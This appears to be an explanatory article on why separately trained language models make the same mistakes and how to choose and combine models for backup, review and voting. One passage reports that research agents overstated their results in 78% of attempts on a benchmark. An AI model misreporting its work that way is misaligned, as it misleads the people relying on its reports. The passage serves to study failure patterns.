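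Estimates of quantities that already have a true value avoid the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on small models making rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. So thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty from different models were equivalent to about 1.65. Models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than others. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, but removing those questions made little difference.

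### The dispute over difficulty

A and B might fail together because they share some hidden defect, or because the 60 tasks are hard for any model. Difficulty adjustment tries to separate these explanations. Researchers usually borrow a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question from the full table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

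P(correct) = σ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i sets how easy the question is, a_i sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. If two models still err together more often than these probabilities predict, difficulty hasn't explained all of their similarity.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a small independent study, applied this method to 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation left after adjustment was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the joint failure was consistent with shared difficulty. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between model families.

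The figures 0.498 and −0.018 come from different measures, so the fall from one to the other is less dramatic than it looks. CAPA counts matching wrong answers, while the adjusted correlation uses only whether each model was right or wrong. Zinner also had enough shared questions to compare only 4.2% of the possible pairs of models.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes a more careful version of the case. It reanalyses the same two leaderboards as the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on. Once the researchers allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

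They then showed why this doesn't settle the matter. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common, the adjusted correlations almost disappeared. As they added other developers' models, the correlations among the OpenAI models reappeared. They got the same result with simple programs that predict people's incomes, where forty programs of one type appeared unrelated until other types were added. If every model in the data has the same weakness, the weakness looks like difficulty in the questions, because there is no model without it for comparison.

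Part of the result follows from how the method is fitted. A standard fit sets each question's difficulty so that the models' deviations from their predicted scores roughly cancel out. If one model does better than predicted on a question, others must do worse than predicted. The average remaining correlation is therefore close to zero or slightly negative, whatever caused the failures. The pattern across pairs of models can still be informative, but a median correlation near zero is weak evidence that the failures have no hidden cause in common. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough set of hidden factors can make any pattern of joint failures look independent.

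Goel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about difficulty with a simpler test. They sorted questions into bands by the share of models that missed them and calculated similarity in each band. Similarity was about the same in every band, rising slightly for the hardest questions, so they judged that difficulty did not explain why similarity increases with accuracy. Their conclusion is limited to that trend across models, while Zinner and Jo's team were explaining the overall level of joint failure.

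| Study | How it handles difficulty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goel and colleagues | Compares similarity, including matching wrong answers, across bands of easier and harder questions | Similarity nearly constant |
| Zinner | Estimates the difficulty of each question | Median correlation near zero |
| Jo and colleagues | Estimates the difficulty of each answer option, so a tempting wrong option counts as difficult | Correlation much smaller, but dependent on which models are included |
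| Tieman and Markou | Allows for tempting wrong answers on each question, but not for hard questions | Some pairs still share more wrong answers than others |

Some evidence suggests that models share causes of failure beyond difficulty. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that differences in subject knowledge didn't explain. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as their family or the group that contributed them. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning with 12 models, also attributes overlapping failures to both ability and training background. Zinner, however, found almost no match between clusters of failures and developers. On Helm, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence.

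The unadjusted count of joint failures is the right one for a team choosing a backup or reviewer. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks are hard, and A fails on 75 of these and B on 80. If they fail independently within the hard group, they fail together on 60 hard tasks (0.75 × 0.8 × 100) and about one easy task. Difficulty then explains nearly all of the correlation between A and B, but B still misses about 60 of A's 100 errors.

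The adjusted figure helps the team decide what to do about those 60 tasks. If A and B share a defect that other models lack, replacing B may help. If the tasks are hard for every available model, the team would do better to spend its money on automatic tests or human review.

### Current models and agent tasks

More recent models still have strongly correlated errors. Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks and on the harder MMLU-Pro. On the mixture, the average error correlation was 0.53 for pairs from the same family and 0.46 for pairs from different families. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports much higher correlations when models guessed the results of statistical analyses before seeing the data. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had an error correlation of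 0.96, but this figure is based on only 34 estimates.

A lower correlation may not prevent many joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team learns far more from testing the pair it intends to use than from checking whether the models belong to different families.

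For groups larger than two, the team also has to count how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen ran 67 models on a set of 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because in a large group at least one model is likely to guess right. When Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, all the models tested failed together on 12.7% of them.

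Shared failure is harder to measure on agent tasks because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran each model four times on 69 long programming tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 10.1% of attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% at least once and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 24.6%. If these three failed independently, all three would fail on about 26 tasks. But every model in the study, including these three, failed the same 38 tasks on all four attempts. At least one model solved each of the other 31, more than the 22 that Opus, the strongest model, solved in its four attempts. A comparison based on one attempt per model would mix lasting differences between models with luck.

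It is also hard to tell whether two agents have made the same mistake, since they don't choose from a list of options. *ProbeAgent* (2026) analysed 961 failures by agents built from various models and supporting software. It first sorted the failures into eight broad categories, and 264 of them counted as incomplete work. When it sorted by specific error, those 264 fell into 163 groups, and no group among all 961 failures had more than 11. Some of these specific errors persisted when the model or its supporting software changed.

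Broad failure categories can exaggerate how much agents have in common. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), eight models attempted 100 research tasks, and 78% of the attempts overstated their results. If every model overstated its results at that rate, two independent models would both do so on about 61% of tasks. The high rate is a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that the models fail together more often than they would by chance.

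A better source is a table of every agent's result on every task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) assembled one from public records of 19 coding agents, built on 14 language models, that each attempted the same 500 software repairs. A team could use such records to count joint failures before paying for its own tests, but would still need to check the result on its own code.

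## Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

A team that finds two models failing together needs to know why before it pays for a third, but the correlation alone doesn't reveal the cause. Spiro, for example, suggests that forecasting models err together because of overlapping training data, similar preference training or similar architecture, and the forecasts are consistent with all three explanations.

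### Causes outside the models

When separately trained models make the same mistake, the easiest cause to check is the task itself. Suppose a manager asks for sales from "the last month", meaning the last 30 days, and two models both report the previous calendar month. They made the same mistake only because the instruction was ambiguous, and human programmers working from an ambiguous specification can do the same. Retrieved documents can also cause shared mistakes. Many systems search a company's files and paste the results into the prompt, so if the search returns an outdated refund policy, every model that relies on it will quote the old terms. A wrong answer key can make models appear to fail together when their answers are correct. A team can address all of these problems without changing models, by rewriting the instruction, giving each model its own search, and checking by hand the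 questions that every model is marked wrong on.

Ali detected no link between one model's errors on different questions when the model answered each question independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Two models that share a prompt might be misled in the same way. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, found that rewording the prompt alone changed a single model's predictions, so a team can vary the prompts as well as the models.

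### The same web

Developers train their models on large parts of the public internet. If a misconception is common there, several models can learn it independently. If the web has little on a subject, they may all guess from the same related material.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from competing companies on the features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they misjudged the same features, in the same direction and by similar amounts. The paper attributes this to training material that the companies have in common. That is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models and could not vary the training data, so they can't rule out that something else the four models share caused the errors.

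*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All the models missed six of them, and when GPT and Claude chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. A learned misconception would produce that pattern, whereas guesses would be spread across different wrong answers. A faulty question could also produce it, and the study doesn't rule out either explanation.

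Buyers can do little about the overlap in models' web training data. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organisations to vary the training approach as well as the model, and to add human review and rule-based checks. The review and checks are easier to put in place, and automatic checks don't depend on web content.

### Training on other models' answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the teacher gets a tax rule wrong and its answer ends up in the training data, the student may learn the wrong rule. This can happen even when no one means to copy a rival. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now write training examples, filter web text, label preferred answers and judge outputs. If two developers use the same model for this work, both of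 their models could pick up its mistakes.

Distillation is a standard technique, but it has become politically contentious because American officials and AI companies have accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models. A team that pairs an American model with a Chinese one for diversity may be pairing a model with one trained on its outputs.

### Hidden traits and common ancestry

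Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also pick up traits its training data never mentions. As Feng and colleagues describe the experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls continued lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any reply that contained anything else. A student trained on the lists often came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student shared a base model, the model each started from before its extra training. Their explanation was that the two start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so training the student to match the teacher's output tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways too.

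Two later experiments support the importance of a shared base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences between the model families OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and none transferred. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, which is more relevant to shared errors because the answers can be right or wrong. A teacher model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions, and student models were trained on those answers. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters by 17 percentage points, and by 32 in a second version of the experiment. A student from another family scored 9.5%, about the same as without the training.

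A shared base helps a great deal, but it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models that differed in controlled ways. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs |
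| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its finished text. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass a preference from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers commonly train small models on a larger model's probabilities, so a small, cheap reviewer from the writer's model family could have inherited more preferences than its size suggests.

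Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it vanished when all of the student's weights were retrained instead of a small add-on, and usually faded when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Feng and colleagues answer that full retraining needs far more data. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. With enough extra lists, the fully retrained student picked up the preference too.

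A mistake that is visible in a teacher model's answers, such as a wrong tax rule, can pass to any student model trained on them. Traits that aren't visible in the answers pass mainly between models built on the same base model, so a buyer who knows which base each model came from can avoid most of that risk by choosing models with different bases.

Buyers often don't know whether two models share ancestry. In Kim and colleagues' study, a model from Google and one from Writer shared nearly all their wrong answers but had no publicly stated connection. Even specialists can be mistaken about ancestry. Tang and colleagues discovered that a set of public research models, released to show the effect of different starting weights, actually had the same ones, and they had to train replacements. Testing models jointly can at least expose a suspicious pair, whatever the developers have disclosed.

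### Similar preference training

After pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, developers fine-tune it on sample instructions and answers. They then usually train it on judgements of which answers are better. If raters at several companies reward agreeable answers, the companies' models may all learn to go along with a customer's false premise.

This later training seems to build on similarity that is already there. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled answers from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 model families after each stage of training. A model's answers to the same open-ended question were already very alike after training on sample instructions, and preference training made them only modestly more so. They then fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on other subjects. When asked for metaphors about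 five new topics, the model clearly favoured one image for four of them. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted the image only after five to seven copies. So fine-tuning mostly brought out preferences from pretraining. But how often an image appeared in the pretraining text did not predict which one the model favoured, so common phrases on the web don't fully explain these preferences.

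Fortier and colleagues measured how much each model repeats itself, not how much two models resemble each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models from the same two families with each other and found a larger effect. During preference training, the distance in meaning between their answers fell by about a third, from 0.252 to 0.172. Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, so their preference training may be more alike than that of models from two rival companies. Neither study counted wrong answers. A team that rents models can't change their preference training, and Fortier and colleagues doubt that changes after pretraining would be enough on their own.

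### Similar internal representations

Models may also become more alike as they improve. Goel and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that models' internal representations of the world become more similar as their abilities grow. If all good models approach the same accurate representation, that would explain why they share right answers, but to share wrong answers their representations must also be wrong in the same places. Goel and colleagues did not test whether similar representations explain why more accurate models share more mistakes.

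Gorbett and colleagues found that two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.25 when they judged claims by the models' written answers, and 0.28 when they used classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The similarity therefore doesn't come only from how models phrase their answers, although the classifiers were trained on the same labelled claims and may have added some shared errors of their own. If ability itself makes models alike, a buyer can avoid shared errors only by accepting a weaker model, which would make other errors.

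### Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence of sameness comes from questions with no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is what distillation might produce, but GPT and Qwen models also scored high with models outside their own families. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or synthetic data as possible causes but leave the question open.

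Those similarity scores are less striking when compared with a suitable baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, while answers to the same request that express different ideas score about 0.7. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows whether their answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale but gave up because they suspected that most came from language models.

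Models that write similar text also don't necessarily make the same errors. Two models could describe a medicine in nearly the same words but give different doses, or write very different leaflets with the same wrong dose. An embedding of the whole text can easily fail to capture the dose. In Tieman and Markou's tests, differences in meaning had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how often equally capable models shared wrong answers.

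Their own measure did somewhat better. They compressed two models' answers together, as a zip program would, and measured how much space the shared patterns saved. They then removed the savings predictable from length and the mix of characters alone. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers, but the correlation was only −0.15, or −0.22 after they also controlled for differences in meaning. The measure might help a team shortlist models when it has no answer key, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace a joint test.

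### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked the models for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Artificial Hivemind requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They couldn't tell whether distillation, shared data or similar training methods caused the declines.

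Qiu and colleagues followed 15 openly available models from five families between 2024 and 2026. They too found convergence when they used embeddings, with the distance between models falling by 10%. But 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly showed divergence. Some of these differences don't help catch errors, such as how a model ends its reply, which diverged most. However, a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content, which agreed better with human judgements of meaning than embeddings did, also showed models moving 9.6% further apart.

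*The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how far 105 models' answer choices departed from the consensus. Within the six major developers' lines, later releases tended to be closer to the consensus, but once the study separated small models from flagships, the trend was so weak that it could have been chance. The newest Claude models had moved away from the consensus again.

So models seem to be converging on the general substance of their answers, while the details may be diverging. But none of these three studies tracked wrong answers. If the link that Kim's and Goel's teams found between accuracy and similar errors holds for newer models, joint failures will make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain. A team that relies on a pair of models should repeat its joint test whenever either developer releases a new version, because the new model may share more or fewer errors with its partner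 than the old one did.

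## Choosing the models and combining their answers

A joint test also gives a team the oracle accuracy of any set of models, the share of tasks that at least one of them gets right. In the 1,000-task example, model A is right on 900 tasks, model B is right on 880, and both are wrong on 60, so their oracle accuracy is 94%. The better model, A, scores 90% alone. To beat A, the system must return B's answer on some of the 40 tasks that only B gets right, and on fewer of the 60 tasks that only A gets right. So the team has to decide both which models to include and how to combine their answers.

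### Eight rules for picking a set

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu et al., 2026) compared eight ways of picking models from a pool of 23, which ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Two used only public information about a model's size and family. For a third, GPT-5 researched the models and chose among them. The other five used results on 15,500 training questions to rank models by accuracy, by how much their right answers differed, by how much their wrong answers differed, or by accuracy combined with either kind of difference. Most of the resulting sets had 3 to 20 models.

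The researchers then combined each set's answers in three ways. A router sent each question to one model, based only on the question. A majority vote grouped answers with similar meanings and returned one from the largest group. A judge, the openly available model gpt-oss-120b, read the answers and picked one. The test questions came from three hard science benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam.

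Oracle accuracy rose with every increase in set size, but achieved accuracy nearly always fell, usually below that of the best single member. Many of the carefully chosen sets did worse than random ones. Sets from a single family did best, although for most families they still lost accuracy, only less than the other sets did. On Humanity's Last Exam, they were the only sets to beat their best member.

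Each model answered every question five times. The baseline was demanding because the best single member could use all five of its own answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top score for a single model was 29.4% with one answer, 32.2% with a vote among five, and 36.5% when the judge picked from the five. A mixed set of 20 models did worse than its best member, even though it had 100 answers to draw on.

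One problem is that the diversity rules favoured weak models. If a strong model gets 30 questions right and a weak one gets only 5 of the same 30, they differ on 25 of the 30 questions that at least one got right. They look very diverse by this measure, yet the weak model adds no correct answers. When Marjanović and colleagues picked three models for the variety of their right answers, they got DeepSeek-V4, the largest model in the pool, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter chemistry model. In a vote, the two small models can easily outvote the large one.

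Similar accuracy might therefore explain why families did best. Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 were the families that sometimes beat their best member in a vote. The two Gemma models ranked ninth and thirteenth in accuracy on the training questions, and the two OLMo models ranked fifteenth and sixteenth. But each family had only two models in the pool, while most other rules picked sets of at least three, and larger sets did worse. The three most accurate models came from different families, and combining them did not beat the best of them on Humanity's Last Exam. Sets picked for accuracy did gain about two points on one of the other benchmarks when a judge chose the answer. Similar accuracy probably helps, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of set size. That would take pairs of equally accurate models, with some pairs from the same family and others from different families.

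A family set that beats its best member may still be a poor choice. Even with perfect selection, the family sets had fairly low accuracy because most of them left out the strongest models. A buyer who can use DeepSeek-V4 gains little from knowing that two Gemma models do better together than either does alone.

A team also can't rely on product descriptions to find models with different strengths. Marjanović and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama model with two versions that other developers had trained further on physics or chemistry. The ordinary model did better in every science subject, including physics and chemistry.

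### Where mixed sets won

Yang and colleagues report the opposite result on a multiple-choice logic benchmark. Their mixed team beat the best single-model team of the same size by up to 14.28 percentage points, or 18 of the 126 questions, when agents debated by reading each other's answers and revising their own. When the same agents voted instead, the advantage was much smaller and sometimes disappeared. In both cases each agent also had its own persona.

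| Agents | Best single-model team, vote | Mixed team, vote | Best single-model team, debate | Mixed team, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 44.4% | 53.2% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 53.2% |
| 12 | 54.0% | 57.9% | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 54.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% |

The gain is large mostly because single-model teams did so badly in debate. Eight copies of Llama scored 52.4% when they voted but only 35.7% after debating. Anyone free to choose the method would have had them vote, which put them only one question behind the mixed team's 53.2% in debate. When both kinds of team voted, the mixed team finished between two questions behind and five ahead, a difference too small to show much on 126 questions.

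The better-known finding, that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones, has a similar weakness. The score for identical agents is an average over three models, and the two diverse agents differed in persona as well as model. When only the models varied, Yang and colleagues needed four agents to match sixteen identical ones.

The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues mixed three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so none was hundreds of times larger than another. Their questions had fixed options, which made votes easy to count, whereas on two of the three science benchmarks the voting program had to determine whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. Under voting, their mixed team roughly matched the best single-model team, while most sets in the larger study fell behind.

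*Which Models Work Well Together?* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence for mixing models. The researchers picked teams of three from 11 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the best single model, sampled three times, averaged 71.9%, while the three most accurate models together averaged 74.7%. The average rose to 75.5% when the researchers also considered, in choosing the team, how rarely the models failed together and how differently they spread their probabilities over the options. These added criteria changed the team on only three of the seven benchmarks.

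Most of the gain thus came from combining good models, and much less from picking them for their differences. Accuracy had by far the largest weight in the selection score. Teams picked at random scored 70.0% when the system averaged their probabilities, which is below the single model's result, so mixing similarly sized models does not guarantee a gain. The test may also favour mixing, because the models gave a single letter without working through the problem first, and repeated sampling probably helps more when each attempt can reason differently.

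### Choosing partners without an answer key

Measuring joint failure requires tasks with known answers, and many teams have few of them. Yang and colleagues propose instead estimating how many distinct lines of reasoning a set of answers contains, based on how similar the answers are in meaning. The estimate is close to 1 when all the agents write nearly the same thing and can rise to the number of agents. Its correlation with accuracy was about 0.4. Variety among correct answers predicted accuracy better than overall variety did, but a team can't tell which answers are correct without a key. This stronger relationship is also partly automatic, because a group with more correct agents has more correct answers that can differ.

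The compression measure that Tieman and Markou developed needs no answer key either, because it uses answers to 100 open-ended prompts that have nothing to do with the test questions. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 900 bytes together, and the distance would be 1.

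To remove the effect of length and character mix, the researchers randomly shuffled the bytes (roughly, the characters) of every answer 20 times, which changed only their order. They then used regression to predict the real distances from the distances between shuffled answers, and subtracted the predicted distances from the real ones to get a score. A positive score means that two models' answers are further apart than length and characters alone would suggest. This correction was essential because greater uncorrected distance was weakly linked to more shared wrong answers, not fewer.

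The earlier figure of −0.22 for the link between this score and shared wrong answers is a partial correlation. It holds fixed the pair's average accuracy, the gap in accuracy between the two models, and the difference in meaning between their answers. To three decimal places it is −0.216, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Pairs with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but six of the results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. When the researchers measured meaning with two stronger embedding models, the correlation shrank to −0.128 and −0.106.

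A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank, but choosing varied models still improved the vote. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible sets of five models and compared the 200 most varied with other sets of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the varied sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, about a tenth fewer, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. This comparison with other sets of five helps a team decide which models to combine, but it doesn't show whether the combination beats its best member. The method seems most useful for choosing between candidates that are about equally accurate.

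### Ways of combining the answers

Voting is the simplest method when answers are short enough to match, such as a number or a letter. If the models also give the probability of each option, the system can average the probabilities, which gives more influence to confident models. It can also learn from past results how much weight to give each model. For the teams that Teng and colleagues selected, learned weights scored 75.5%, barely above the 75.4% from plain averaging.

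A voting system can also abstain when there is no majority and pass the question to a person, which is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than a delay. In Tieman and Markou's experiment, at least three of the five models had to agree, and about 16% of questions went unanswered. When the researchers required four models to agree, the varied sets answered fewer questions than the comparison sets but were equally accurate on the questions they did answer.

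Long answers are harder to vote on because two good reports on the same subject rarely match. Instead, another model can act as a judge and return one answer unchanged, or it can write a new answer based on all of them, which is called synthesis. *RMoA* (2025) includes prompts for both methods. Under the judge prompt, the model must give the number of the best response and the reasons for choosing it. Under the synthesis prompt, the model must write a refined reply instead of copying one, with a warning that some of the answers may be wrong.

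Synthesis can produce a better answer than any of the originals. If one model lists three side effects of a drug and another lists two different ones, the merged reply can contain all five. But if one gives the right dose and the other the wrong one, the model merging them has to choose between the two, as a judge would, and may copy the wrong dose into an otherwise correct answer.

### A threshold for selection

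Maryanskyy and colleagues describe the problem of picking an answer with a simple model that they call the selection bottleneck. Let M be the average accuracy of the members, which is what the system would score if it picked an answer at random, and let O be their oracle accuracy. Selector quality, s, is 0 for random picking and 1 for a selector that always finds a right answer when there is one. The system's accuracy is then

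Q = M + s(O − M)

Mixing helps if Q is higher than the accuracy of the best single member, μ. Setting Q equal to μ and solving for s gives the threshold:

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

For A and B, M is 89% and O is 94%, so the threshold is (90 − 89)/(94 − 89), or 0.2. Exactly one of the two models is right on 100 tasks. Always choosing A's answer gets 60 of these right, so a selector has to get more than 60 right. Suppose the team instead pairs A with a weaker model C, which is wrong on 300 tasks, including 70 of the 100 that A gets wrong.

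| Pair | Accuracies | Oracle accuracy | Threshold | Correct picks needed when only one model is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 90% and 88% | 94% | 0.20 | More than 60 of 100 |
| A and C | 90% and 70% | 93% | 0.77 | More than 230 of 260 |

The oracle accuracies are nearly the same, but C is much harder to use. C offers 30 chances to correct A and 230 chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. This is probably why oracle accuracy was a poor guide in the experiment with 23 models. The threshold also rises when errors overlap more, because the oracle accuracy is then closer to the best member's accuracy.

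The formula doesn't explain what makes a selector good. A selector that always returns the best model's answer sits exactly at the threshold, so passing the threshold only means beating that simple rule. The formula also assumes that selecting among several answers from one model gains nothing. The results on Humanity's Last Exam contradict this, since letting a judge pick from one model's five answers raised the top score from 29.4% to 36.5%. The fairer value for μ is therefore the best model's score when the same selector picks from several of its answers. If that raised A from 90% to 92%, the threshold for A and B would rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

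Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging code to writing fiction. Each team of three models produced one final answer, which judges compared with a single answer from Claude Opus. A 50% win rate means the two were equally good. In the main comparison, the judges that picked a team's answer also scored it, so the researchers repeated the scoring with independent judges.

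| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges pick | 93% | 73% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges pick | 81% | 61% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote for the best answer | 50% | 51% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges pick | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis | 18% | 31% |

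With independent judges, the lead of the mixed team with GPT-5.4 fell from 31 points above parity to 11. The order of the methods stayed nearly the same, which supports the claim that selection matters. But the baseline was always Opus, so if GPT-5.4 or Gemini were better at these tasks, a judge could have beaten the baseline simply by favouring that model, and a buyer could have done the same by using it alone. The researchers left the comparison between the team and its strongest member to future work.

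The poor result for synthesis is also hard to interpret, because Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote the merged answers. The comparison is therefore partly between Sonnet's writing and Opus's. Before concluding that merging doesn't work, a team should try it with its strongest model writing the final answer.

The team that included Haiku, the weakest model in the study, got the best result. The researchers suggest that a weak answer makes the best one stand out, but they hadn't planned this comparison. Adding Haiku also meant removing GPT-5.4, so either change could explain the result. At most, it suggests that a weak member does little harm when the judge can recognise its bad answers.

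### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) popularized synthesis. In its system, several models answer a request, and a second layer of models reads all the answers and writes new ones. More layers can repeat this step before a single model writes the final reply. Using only openly available models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies to everyday requests. GPT-4 Omni, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57.5%.

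In 2025 Li and colleagues replaced the different models with repeated answers from the single best one, a method they called Self-MoA. It beat the mixed version by 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its advantage was clearest when the mixed models varied in quality. They also identified some situations in which mixing could help.

The two results are compatible, since Wang's team compared a system that makes many model calls with a single model, while Li's team compared two systems that each make many calls. Merging several answers can beat giving one, and merging several answers from the best model can still beat merging answers from different models. As another explanation, Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesize that repeated rounds of merging filter out bad answers and so raise selector quality above the threshold, but their experiment used only one round.

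Later work suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on having different models. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) ran several methods with gpt-oss-120b as the only model. Averaged over nine benchmarks, a single answer scored 74.2%, repeated sampling 76.3%, and merging answers with Mixture-of-Agents 77.7%. On a programming benchmark, merging raised the score from 73.3% to 82.5%, while repeated sampling reached only 75.8%. But on a set of algebra questions, merging did worse than a single answer.

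Adding layers also adds chances to lose a good answer. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the method to computer hardware design, points out that a correct solution from one layer can disappear when the next layer merges it badly or introduces an error. A system can reduce this risk by keeping the original answers and using a judge or an automatic test to compare them with the merged one.

### A selection procedure

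Before comparing models, the team should divide its labelled tasks into one group for choosing the models and another for the final check. The first group doesn't have to be huge, since Teng and colleagues kept most of their method's advantage with a few hundred examples. The tasks should resemble the team's real work, because a set of models that does well on science questions may do badly on customer complaints.

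Next, the team should find the best single member. For a fair comparison, it should test each strong candidate with the method planned for the combined system, such as five answers and a judge.

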